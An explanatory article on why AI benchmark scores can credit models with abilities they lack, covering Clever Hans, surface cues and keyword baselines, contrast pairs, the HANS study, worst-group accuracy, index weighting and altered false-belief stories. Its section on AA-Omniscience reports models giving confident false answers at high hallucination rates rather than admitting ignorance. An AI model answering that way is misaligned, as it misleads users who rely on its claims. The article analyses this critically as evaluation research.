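# How benchmark scores credit AI systems with capabilities they lack: shortcuts, keyword matching and simple baselines

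## What a benchmark score is meant to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and most readers take a high score as a sign that the model has some ability, such as reasoning or interpreting X-rays. But a system can sometimes find the right answers without that ability, and its score is the same either way. Psychologists ran into this problem when testing people and animals, well before there were computers to test, and much of the vocabulary for describing it comes from them.

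The unit of a benchmark is the item, one question together with its correct answer. Here is an item of a kind that developmental psychologists use with small children:

> Sally puts her ball in the basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the ball to the box. Sally comes back. Where will Sally look for her ball?
>
> Possible answers: in the basket; in the box.

The correct answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move the ball to the box and still believes it is where she left it. Psychologists call this a false-belief task. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces such tasks to experiments that Wimmer and Perner published in 1983. The task is meant to test theory of mind, which includes keeping track of another person's false beliefs. That ability may not be needed to answer "basket", since some very crude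 rules give the same answer.

Run a system over all the items, count the right answers and divide by the number of items, and the result is the aggregate accuracy. It means little without the chance level, the accuracy to expect from random guessing. With two possible answers, as in the Sally story, the chance level is 50%; with four it is 25%. A score of 60% is therefore poor in the first case and fairly good in the second. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, had to compare benchmarks with anything from two to seven possible answers, and corrected for this with Cohen's kappa:

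κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the observed accuracy and P_e is the accuracy that guessing would give. Kappa is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect score. The 60% accuracy above gives a kappa of 0.2 with two answer choices and about 0.47 with four.

On a benchmark, "correct" only means "agrees with the answer key". When Ying and colleagues gave 117 people a sample of 30 items from each of nine benchmarks, the people agreed with the key 69.7% of the time on average. On a benchmark about whether a remark is supportive, they agreed with it 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from flipping a coin.

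A battery is several benchmarks or subtests reported together, often as one average. A current example is the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis computes from nine evaluations. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each make up a quarter of the index, which the firm describes as "a helpful synthesis of overall language model intelligence". A probe set, by contrast, is a small set of items written to test one capability. Forty variations on the Sally story, with different names and containers, would make a probe set for false belief.

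### From the score to the capability

Nobody much cares where Sally looks for her ball. What people want to know, as Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, puts it about mathematics, is whether the system can do the thing in general, because that determines whether it can file a tax return or teach a child. Yet researchers mostly report benchmark results as if the score and the capability were the same. Between the two lies an argument, which usually goes unstated:

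1. The system answered most of the items correctly.
2. Answering most of the items correctly requires capability X.
3. Therefore the system has capability X.

If the first two lines are true, the third follows. The first is a matter of record, and anyone with the items and access to the system can check it. The second is a much broader claim because it covers every method the system might use to reach the answers, including methods nobody has thought of yet. A single workable method that does without X makes it false. The argument therefore depends mainly on the second line, which a high score does nothing to support.

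For people, a high test score is often good evidence of the ability being tested. A teenager who gets most of an algebra paper right, unaided, can almost certainly do algebra. There are other ways to get a good mark, such as picking up a statistical quirk in how examiners word the wrong options, but they are harder for a teenager than the algebra. They may well be easier for a program trained on a large part of the internet. Melanie Mitchell (2024), in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, a reply to a headline in the journal *Nature*, suspects that large language models are better than any earlier system at finding subtle word associations that predict the answers. A test that measures ability well in schoolchildren can therefore measure it badly in software. Mitchell also complains more generally that a name like "reading comprehension" records only what a benchmark's creators hope it tests.

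Adding questions to a benchmark makes its score more precise but does not show that the score measures a capability. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, considers a model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly, which someone then reads as "has strong reasoning ability". If the questions are a random sample, the model's accuracy of 86% has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. With 50,000 questions, the margin would shrink to about a third of a point, but it would still only describe how the model would do on more questions of the same kind. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) writes the general pattern as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with some assumptions A. Inferring performance on more questions of the same kind requires statistical assumptions: the test items must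 be independent of the model, drawn independently from a single distribution, and numerous enough. Inferring a capability also requires an argument that links the items to that capability.

The strength of that link is called construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the capability it is said to measure. The idea goes back to *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which uses "construct" for an attribute, such as anxiety, that psychologists postulate to explain how people do on a test. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test X whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation is not in dispute, but the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety is open to dispute, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would presumably sweat too. Cronbach and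 Meehl then add more evidence to the example. Scores on X also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, but hardly at all with the student's vocational aims or social class, which supports the anxiety interpretation by counting against ambition.

A model can get benchmark items right without having the capability the benchmark is meant to measure, and the people who build benchmarks do not always check for this. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity. That figure is generous, since it includes articles whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments from the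 US standards agency, describes consistent practices for valid AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

### Clever Hans

The standard example of a false second premise is Hans, a Russian trotter who answered questions by tapping his right forefoot. In 1904 his owner, a former mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, showed him daily in Berlin. Asked to add two fifths and a half, Hans tapped nine and then ten, for nine tenths. He also gave the factors of 28, told the time and spelled out words using a numbered table of letters. Experienced educators put him at about the level of a child of thirteen or fourteen. Fraud seemed unlikely, because von Osten charged nothing and Hans also answered other people while his owner was away. In September thirteen men, including a circus manager, watched for signals and detected none of the kinds that trainers use.

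The psychologist Carl Stumpf then began a longer investigation. His co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments in October and November. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911), a translation of the German book of 1907, describes them in detail. Pfungst varied two things.

Pfungst varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether Hans could see the questioner. For the first test, he held up cards with numbers that only the horse could see and asked Hans to tap the number. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans heard both. Pfungst mixed these trials with ordinary ones, in which the questioner knew the answer, so that nobody could blame the failures on a tired or uncooperative horse. To block Hans's view of the questioner, he used a pair of large blinders.

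| Test | Ordinary condition | Altered condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numbers from cards | Questioner knows the number: 98% right (42 trials) | Questioner does not know: 8% right (49 trials) |
| Adding two numbers | Questioner knows both: 29 right out of 31 | Questioner knows only one: 3 right out of 31 |
| Tapping a requested number, with blinders | Hans sees the questioner: 89% right (56 trials) | Hans does not see the questioner: 6% right (35 trials) |

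In one run, von Osten himself asked the questions. Hans tapped 14 for a card showing an 8 when von Osten didn't know what the card was, and tapped 8 once he did. Pfungst attributed the few successes in the altered conditions to chance. In another 11 trials with the blinders, Pfungst couldn't tell whether Hans had seen around the edge, so he counted those separately.

So Hans needed to see somebody who knew the answer, and Pfungst worked out why by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten bent his head and trunk very slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. At the right number von Osten's head jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Von Osten didn't know he was doing this, and the other people who got good answers out of Hans did it too. Pfungst had observers use stopwatches to check that the jerk came before Hans stopped. The timings were clear for two of the questioners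 but rather messy for von Osten, whose movements were the smallest. Pfungst got better proof by making the movements on purpose, which let him obtain any number he liked, and by holding still, which could spoil the answers.

In the ordinary condition, Hans scored 98% on the number cards, about what a horse that could read numbers would score. More trials of the same kind would only have confirmed that figure. Harder questions would not have helped either, because the questioner's head jerks at the right moment for a fraction just as it does for a 3. Hans was exposed by comparing trials where the questioner knew the answer with trials where the questioner didn't, a difference that should affect a horse that reads posture but not one that can count. Hans's admirers already knew that he did badly when the questioner didn't know the answer, but they thought he was making fun of people he had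 stopped respecting.

For some purposes, it does not matter how a system gets its answers as long as they are right. Cronbach and Meehl mention an employer who does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, provided that the score on a block test predicts something he does care about. A benchmark score can be useful in the same way, without showing that the system has a particular capability, as long as the conditions of use resemble those of the test. Hans was reliable only for people who already knew the answer, so he could not help anyone who needed a calculation done.

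### Shortcuts, surface cues and baselines

A shortcut is any way of getting items right without using the capability being tested. Mitchell gives the example of a system that classified photographs of skin cancers partly by whether they included a ruler, since photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one. In text benchmarks, a shortcut usually depends on a surface cue, which is a feature of an item's wording or form that predicts the correct answer but has no bearing on the capability. The word "not" is a surface cue if it appears mostly in items whose answer is "false".

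Pacchiardi and colleagues name this whole family of failures after the horse, and the comparison works up to a point. Pfungst could remove Hans's cue without changing the questions because it came from the questioner, but a surface cue is part of the test item itself, so removing it means changing the test.

This is one reason why researchers often start instead with a baseline, a deliberately simple method that they run on the same items to see how high a score is possible without the capability. Pfungst removed the cue and left Hans everything that a counting horse would need, whereas a baseline has the cues but lacks the capability. A program that only counts words, for instance, has no beliefs about Sally's beliefs. If such a program gets most of the items right, the second premise is false for that benchmark, whatever other systems score on it. A more capable system may still have the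 capability and use it to answer the items. Pacchiardi and colleagues found word-counting programs that did well on several benchmarks. They also found signs that some language models were relying on the same word patterns, but they call this evidence inconclusive. A low baseline score is less conclusive than a high one, because it rules out only the simple methods that somebody tried.

Shortcuts are distinct from contamination, in which test items appear in a system's training data and the system can repeat their answers. A shortcut also works on unseen items, so a fresh or secret set of questions deals with contamination but can leave every shortcut in place.

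## How an average hides what a system can and cannot do

A system may solve some items on a benchmark with the capability being tested, get others right by following a cue, and guess at the rest. Aggregate accuracy combines the correct answers from all three.

Let c be the share of items that the system solves with the capability. Of the remaining items, a share s carries a cue that the system follows, and the cue points to the right answer a fraction h of the time. On everything else the system guesses and is right at the chance level, g. The solved items contribute c to the accuracy. The remaining share of items is 1 − c, of which the cued ones contribute (1 − c)·s·h and the guesses (1 − c)·(1 − s)·g. Added together:

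Acc = c + (1 − c)[s·h + (1 − s)·g]

Here s and h describe only the items that the capability leaves unsolved. Nobody can identify those items in advance, but a researcher can count cues over the whole benchmark. Using those counts in the formula assumes that whether the capability solves an item is independent of whether the item carries a cue and whether the cue is right. That is often doubtful, since the items with helpful cues may also be the easy ones. Suppose that 60% of items carry a cue, that 90% of those cues are right, and that a system can solve half the items. If the assumption holds, the system's accuracy is 87%. If the half it can solve all carry helpful cues, the other half consists mostly of items with no cue or a misleading one, and accuracy is only 74%.

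A score of 74% alone gives one equation with four unknowns. The number of answer choices usually settles g, the chance of a lucky guess, but the other three can vary together without changing the score. With two choices, 74% fits a system that solves 48% of the items and uses no cues, one that solves about 32% and follows a fairly common cue, or one that solves nothing and follows a more common cue. Cohen's kappa cannot distinguish these cases, because it corrects only for luck and counts success from cues as ability. For 74% with two choices, kappa is 0.48, which equals c, the share of items solved, only if the system uses no cues.

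### Two systems that score 74%

Take the two extreme cases. System A has no capability at all (c = 0), but 60% of the items carry a cue that it follows (s = 0.6), and the cue is right 90% of the time (h = 0.9). System B solves 48% of the items and guesses the rest. With two answer choices, their scores are:

- A: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74
- B: 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.5 = 0.74

Suppose someone rewrites the items so that the cue points to the wrong answer nine times in ten, without making them harder. With h = 0.1, A's score falls to 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 26%, well below chance. B doesn't use the cue, so it still scores 74%.

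The average of the original and reversed scores determines c. Across the two versions, the cue is right exactly half the time, so following it gives an average of 50%, the same as guessing. A's scores average 50%, which gives c = 0, and B's average 74%, which gives c = 0.48.

Another way to separate A from B is to score by contrast pairs. A contrast pair is two nearly identical items whose small difference changes the correct answer. In a second version of the Sally story, for instance, Sally could watch through a window while Anne moves the ball, which would change the answer from the basket to the box. The system gets credit for a pair only if it answers both items correctly.

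If the cue lies in the wording that the two items share, A gives the same answer to both members of a cued pair. One of those answers must be wrong, so A gets no credit for any cued pair. On the other 40% of pairs, it guesses both answers and gets both right a quarter of the time, for a total of 10%. If B solves either both members of a pair or neither, it solves 48% of pairs and guesses both answers correctly on a quarter of the remaining 52%, for a total of 61%. If its successes on the two members were independent instead, it would get 0.74 × 0.74, or about 55%, so the assumption about B matters only a little.

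| Scoring method | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 74% | 74% |
| Accuracy with the cue reversed | 26% | 74% |
| Contrast pairs, both answers right | 10% | 61% |

Random guessing would get 25% of the pairs right, so A does worse than chance. Random guessing would also give the two members of a pair different answers half the time, which is more often than A does.

### HANS

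Some real systems have behaved much like System A, though they do not divide their items so neatly. The classic demonstration concerns natural language inference, in which a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the first implies the second. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, although it contains the same words. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that systems trained on MNLI, a standard benchmark for this task, were mostly checking for shared words and phrases.

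They built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) around three such heuristics. For each heuristic, they made five sentence templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. Each template produced 1,000 items, for 30,000 in all. They chose the vocabulary so that almost any noun could plausibly go with any verb, which prevented a system from answering by relying on which sentence was more likely. The possible answers were "entailment" and "non-entailment", so random guessing would score 50%.

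The table gives the results for BERT, then a state-of-the-art language model, which scored 84% on MNLI itself.

| The heuristic: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is... | An item on which it fails | BERT where the heuristic is right | BERT where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| made up of words from the premise (lexical overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 95% | 16% |
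| an unbroken stretch of the premise (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 99% | 4% |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 98% | 16% |

The six figures average about 55%, but BERT was almost perfect on half the test and almost always wrong on the other half. Reported alone, the average would have made BERT look as if it was guessing at items it found too hard. On passive sentences like the ones about the judge and the actor, it got 100% where the answer was "entailment" and 0% where it was not. Scoring by pairs would have given it no credit for these sentences.

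People's errors followed a different pattern. Crowd workers found HANS rather hard, but they showed no sign of using the heuristics. They were right on 75% of the entailment items and 77% of the non-entailment items. Three linguists who had not seen HANS before averaged 97%.

BERT could fail badly on these sentences and still score 84% on MNLI because MNLI appears to contain very few like them. Of the 392,702 examples in its training set, McCoy and colleagues counted only 261 that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic, the broadest of the three. If the test set has a similar mix, a system that got every such item wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point.

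The three heuristics in their strict form can't account for much of BERT's 84% on MNLI. Another 2,158 training examples fit the lexical overlap heuristic, so it applies to only about 0.6% of the training set. This weakens the suggestion by McCoy and colleagues that high scores on inference benchmarks may come from invalid heuristics instead of a deeper understanding of language. A looser rule, such as answering "entailment" when most of the words match, might account for more of the score, but HANS does not measure that. HANS does show that BERT's MNLI score did not indicate how BERT handled word order in sentences like these.

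McCoy and colleagues also retrained BERT with 30,000 extra examples built from the HANS templates, and it then scored 100% on all six parts of HANS. So BERT was able to learn the distinctions, but MNLI had provided little training signal for them. Even the perfect score is ambiguous, because when they left some sentence types out of the extra training, BERT did well on some of the missing types and got 0% on others, including passives whose answer was "entailment". It may have learned from the remaining passives that passive sentences never entail anything, which would be a new shortcut. All these figures come from 2019 systems and are not evidence about current models.

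### Worst-group accuracy

HANS works by splitting the items into groups and looking at each one separately. Researchers often reduce such a split to its lowest figure, the worst-group accuracy. The average, by contrast, weights each group by its size. For System A, the calculation looks like this:

| Group | Share of items | A's accuracy | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue is right | 54% | 100% | 54 points |
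| Cue is wrong | 6% | 0% | 0 points |
| No cue | 40% | 50% | 20 points |

System A's worst-group accuracy is 0% because it gets every item with a misleading cue wrong, while System B gets 74% in every group. Such items are rare, so these errors lower A's average accuracy by at most six points.

An average can also hide differences between groups of people. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023), a policy article in *Science*, gives the example of a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall. It misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. The same system would have scored far higher than 90% if it had been tested only on light-skinned faces, without being any better at the task.

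A shortcut fails on the worst group, so one might train a system specifically to do well on that group. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) tried this by minimizing the error on the worst group instead of the average error. At first this made no difference. The networks fitted their training data almost perfectly, including the worst group, but still did badly on new items from that group. When combined with stronger regularization, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, the method raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points in three applications, and average accuracy stayed high.

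Worst-group accuracy also has weaknesses. Somebody has to choose the groups first, so a system that depends on a cue nobody has noticed can score equally well in all of them. Scores for small groups are also noisy. In a benchmark of 500 items, the 6% with misleading cues would be 30 items, and a score of 74% on 30 items has a margin of error of about 16 points either way. If there are many small groups, the lowest score is likely to be low partly by chance.

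The average score for a single group can also hide variation within that group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested several training methods on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. One of them, PDE, had slightly better worst-group accuracy than the paper's own method on the original data, but its worst-group accuracy dropped by about 34.7% when the mix of species within the minority group changed.

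### Averages of averages

A battery of tests adds a second layer of averaging, since each subtest score is already an average. One problem is that a plain mean treats all subtests as equally important. Burnell and colleagues point out that in BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, sports understanding therefore counts for as much as causal reasoning.

An average also depends on the weights chosen for its parts. In its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gives 10% of the weight to 40 physics problems and another 10% to accuracy on 3,000 factual questions, so one physics problem affects the index 75 times as much as one factual question. That may be reasonable, given how much harder the physics problems are, but most people who compare two index scores probably don't know about this difference in weight.

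High scores on some subtests can also offset total failure on another. A system that scores 87.5% on four subtests and zero on a fifth averages 70%, the same as a system that scores 70% on all five. Someone choosing a system for the fifth kind of work couldn't tell from the averages that the first system had failed at it.

Milder versions of this are common. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Intelligence Index in October 2026 with the best score on four of the nine evaluations, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work that makes up 15% of the index, it scored below several models, including Grok 4.7, Muse Wonder and Kimi K3.1 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, released the next month, scored two points higher than its predecessor on the Intelligence Index but three points lower on the firm's separate index for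 coding agents. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) traces the lower coding score to a 14-point drop on one subtest, where Sol more often left out key facts.

Averaging over several subtests tends to cancel random errors, but a cue that comes from the habits of question writers can raise the scores on several subtests together. Suppose System A takes five two-choice subtests, named after five different abilities, and its cue works in four of them. It scores 74% on those four and 50% on the fifth, for an average of 69%. The four matching scores look like independent confirmation of a broad ability, although they all come from the same cue.

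### Wrong answers and missing answers

Accuracy also gives a false answer and an admission that the system does not know the same score, zero, although they have very different consequences for a user. Guessing therefore never lowers a system's score and sometimes raises it.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a benchmark that Artificial Analysis built to keep the two apart. Its questions ask for short, exact facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and the system has to answer without looking anything up. The instructions tell it that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another language model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the benchmark reports three figures:

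- accuracy = correct / all questions
- hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)
- net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The hallucination rate is the share of false answers among the questions that the system did not answer correctly. In the first round of results, Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%. Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%, so Grok 4 gave false answers to about 39% of all the questions and GPT-5 to about 49%.

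The differences were much larger in autumn 2026, on a revised set of 3,000 questions. GPT-6.2 Astra came second on accuracy, but Artificial Analysis measured its hallucination rate at 59%. The lowest rate on the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* was 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. If two models each got 60% of the 3,000 questions right, each would miss 1,200. The model with a 4% hallucination rate would make 48 false statements, and the one with a 59% rate would make 708.

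The hallucination rate counts wrong answers. Artificial Analysis interprets it as a tendency to guess, but some wrong answers will be errors the model learned in training rather than guesses. The rate can also mislead when it is reported alone. The leader on the revised benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, so it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. Because it misses only 21% in total, its hallucination rate is roughly 57%, close to Astra's. A model can easily get a low rate by hardly ever answering, and the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

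The net score is meant to balance the two, but Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth out of the 36 models they tested. In practice, the model that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions.

Much of this disappears again in the Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy on these questions a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. A hallucination rate of 4% instead of 59% adds 2.75 points to the index score.

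### Publishing results item by item

Burnell and colleagues want researchers to stop reporting averages alone. They argue that anyone deciding whether a system is safe to use needs to know where it fails, which an average does not show. They cite an AI system for breast cancer screening that did better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had found. The overall result is a reason to replace the radiologists with the system, but the missed cancers suggest using both.

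They make four recommendations:

1. Report performance separately for features of the items that might affect it, and explain any decision to combine scores.
2. Design benchmarks to test specific capabilities, vary the important features systematically, and label each item with its features.
3. Publish every system's result on every item.
4. Publish the items themselves, with their labels.

The third recommendation, publishing individual results, matters most for finding shortcuts. A breakdown in a paper covers only the groups its authors thought of. With the individual results, an outsider who later suspects that the system relies on a cue can sort the items by that cue and compare the scores, without running the system again. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues cited an analysis that found full results in only 4% of papers at leading AI venues. They suggest several reasons: leaderboards reward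 a single number, conferences limit space, and researchers worry that others will find flaws in their systems.

Breaking down an average takes work to label the items and expertise to decide which features to label. If the data is cut into enough slices, some alarming differences will also appear by chance, so Burnell and colleagues advise choosing the important features in advance and correcting for the number of comparisons.

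Test secrecy is a harder problem, because publishing the items invites contamination. For this reason, Artificial Analysis released only a tenth of the original AA-Omniscience questions. The sample gives a good estimate of a model's overall score, but Jackson and colleagues warn that it is too small for reliable results by subject. Outsiders can therefore check the average but not the breakdown, which they most need to check. A firm could still publish the labels for each secret item and whether the model answered it correctly, but outsiders couldn't search the wording for new cues.

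Some large releases of item-level data exist. Burnell and colleagues praise HELM, a language-model benchmark whose developers published results for every item. More recently, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* introduced OpenEval, an archive of 10 million responses to 155,000 items from widely used benchmarks.

### What an average is good for

Averages are still useful. If a company's work consists of the same kinds of items as the benchmark, in the same proportions, and all mistakes are about equally serious, average accuracy is the figure it needs. An average also uses all the items, so it is much less noisy than any subgroup score. That makes it a reasonable way to check whether a new version of a system has changed overall, or to narrow fifty systems down to five.

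A low average can also be more informative than a high one. Every term added to c in the formula is zero or more, so c, the share of items the system solves with the capability, cannot exceed the accuracy. A system that scores 30% on a sound test, in a format it can handle, therefore solves at most 30% of the items with the capability, whatever cues it follows, while one that scores 90% could be solving anywhere from 0% to 90% of them that way.

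## How keyword and style rules find the right answers

A one-sentence rule can find most of the right answers on a benchmark. The Sally story is a good example of how such rules come about, because anyone can write the stories and check the rules by hand.

A probe set might contain forty false-belief stories in which somebody puts an object in a container, leaves the room and doesn't see it moved to another container. The correct answer is always the original container, so the rule "name the original container" scores 100%. The rule ignores what anyone saw or believes, so it would give the same answer even if the person who put the object away had also moved it.

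The obvious fix is to add forty stories in which Sally stays and watches Anne move the ball. Sally then knows that it is in the box, so the rule's score drops to 50%. But Sally leaves the room only in the first forty stories, so a slightly longer rule can score 100% on all eighty by naming the original container if the story contains the words "left the room" and the new one otherwise.

If we replace twenty of the added stories with ones in which Sally leaves the room, comes back and then watches the move, the "left the room" rule gets these twenty wrong and falls to 75%. A third rule, which names the original container only if Sally was out of the room during the move, scores 100% again. That rule fails if the new container is made of glass, because Sally can see the ball when she comes back.

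| Story | Correct answer | "Name the original container" | "Left the room" rule | "Out during the move" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sally leaves and misses the move | Original | Right | Right | Right |
| Sally stays and watches | New | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Sally leaves, returns, then watches | New | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Sally misses the move, but the new container is glass | New | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

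The extra stories can create a new shortcut. If the set has equal numbers of all four types, three quarters of the answers are "the new container", so a program that always gives that answer scores 75%. To prevent this, the original false-belief stories have to make up half of the set.

It is debatable whether the third rule is still a shortcut, since working out who saw what is a large part of what a false-belief story is supposed to test. A program that does this reliably has at least some of the capability. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) separates the work into parsing the story, tracking the state of the world, and reasoning about beliefs. Its diagnostic tool does the first two for the language model, using a formal language designed for planning programs, and this raised benchmark scores substantially. The paper concludes that a benchmark that can be solved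 with this kind of help may mostly test parsing and tracking.

### Rules that solve published tests

Some published benchmarks have the same weakness as the forty stories. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes one, Hi-ToM, which asks nested questions such as where Nathan thinks that Emma thinks that Jack thinks the beans are. A model being trained on Hi-ToM got over 95% on questions with three or four levels of nesting but 89.5% on those with one or two, the opposite of what we would expect if nesting makes a question harder. A manual check showed that the right answer is usually the place where the object was when the outermost person in the question left the scene. This rule ignores everyone else in the question, and it gets 95% of Hi-ToM right, including 99% of the questions with three or four levels.

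Zhong and colleagues then searched eight benchmarks for similar rules. They showed a language model a sample of items, asked it to suggest shortcuts, turned each suggestion into a program and ran the program on other items. A rule counted as a plausible shortcut if it beat both random guessing and the most common answer by at least 20 percentage points. This test and a separate check for cues such as answer length flagged four of the eight benchmarks: ExploreToM, FANToM, ToMi and Hi-ToM. The rules scored over ten points higher than GPT-4o on these four. They worked especially well on questions about where somebody believes an object is, and much less well on questions about intentions, which tracking objects does not answer.

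Training on such data can make a model worse on other benchmarks. When Zhong and colleagues trained a small model on ExploreToM, its accuracy on that benchmark rose from 49.5% to over 93%, while its accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 38.5% to under 33%. They regard the four benchmarks as harmful for training but acceptable for evaluation. The second claim is hard to accept, because if a rule that ignores most of the question gets 95% on Hi-ToM, a model's score of 95% is weak evidence that it reasons about nested beliefs.

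### Altered false-belief stories

The best-known attempt to show that a language model was following such a rule is *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023). The psychologist Michal Kosinski had reported that GPT-3.5 handled theory-of-mind tasks about as well as nine-year-old children. Ullman made small changes to two stories that the model had passed, which reversed the correct answer.

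In one story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly gave a probability of 98% to "basket" as the place where John thinks the cat is. In all four altered versions the answer should be the box, but the model's preference hardly moved:

| Change to the story | Probability of the original location |
|---|---|
| Both containers are transparent | 94% |
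| The cat is on the containers instead of in them | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat, and John believes him | 97% |
| The question is where Mark thinks the cat is | 99% |

The rule "name the original container" would give these same answers. The last one is the hardest to excuse, because Mark moved the cat himself. The other story was about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 still predicted that Sam would believe the label when she could not read (98%), and even when she had filled the bag and written the label herself (87%).

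The model was also sensitive to details that no reader would notice. In a version with a transparent bag, it mostly predicted that Sam would be delighted to find popcorn, but an accidental double space in the prompt changed its prediction to chocolate. Ullman at first reported the wrong result because of that space. A single prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model can or cannot do a task.

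Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than a good average. A machine that answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 correctly but cannot do 213 × 261 is not 99% of the way to multiplication, since a general method would handle both. The argument works when the altered item needs nothing beyond the method being tested. Kosinski replied, in a passage quoted in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), that Ullman had picked two of his forty tasks and turned them into eight true-belief scenarios. Two tasks are too few to estimate how often a model fails. But true-belief stories belong in the test, because without them a model that follows the simplest rule can score as well as one that understands beliefs.

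A model can also fail an altered story for another reason. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story one step at a time to find out where models went wrong. Their results suggest that models often miss the common-sense point that someone who sees a transparent container will recognize what is in it. A model that misses this could get the story wrong without following any rule about original containers.

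### Later models

Later models do much better on stories of this kind. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on Ullman's principles, because the published ones might have been in the models' training data. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini on the new stories. With its reasoning mode on, Claude got full marks on every alteration except the transparent containers in the object-moving story and the change from "in" to "on". No model solved either of these, though GPT-5 got partial credit for the transparent containers. Claude did worse with its reasoning mode off.

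Claude's reasoning on one of the "on" stories includes the remark "This is a classic false belief task", which looks like a model matching a familiar pattern. De Haan and colleagues instead think the change is trivial only for someone who can picture the room. Neither explanation is established. All the models did well on the story with a transparent bag, so they can at least sometimes infer that people see through transparent things. The models' answer may also be reasonable, since a boy who comes home for a flower might well go to the chest where he left it before he looks around.

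Separate scores for true and false beliefs are more informative than a handful of stories. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports both for 600 questions from a reworded version of ToMi. De Haan and colleagues reproduce the results, three of which are:

| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
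| o1-preview | 100% | 36% | 68% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64% |

o1-preview would have had a perfect score on a test with only false-belief questions, but it got almost two thirds of the true-belief questions wrong. GPT-4o erred in the opposite direction. The models' overall scores, 59.5% and 68%, do not show this difference. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

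*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) found a similar imbalance under tighter controls. It tested 17 open-weight models on twelve scenarios, each with sixteen versions. The versions balance true against false beliefs and vary which of the two locations comes up first, so a rule such as "name the last place mentioned" gives no advantage. Larger models did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones.

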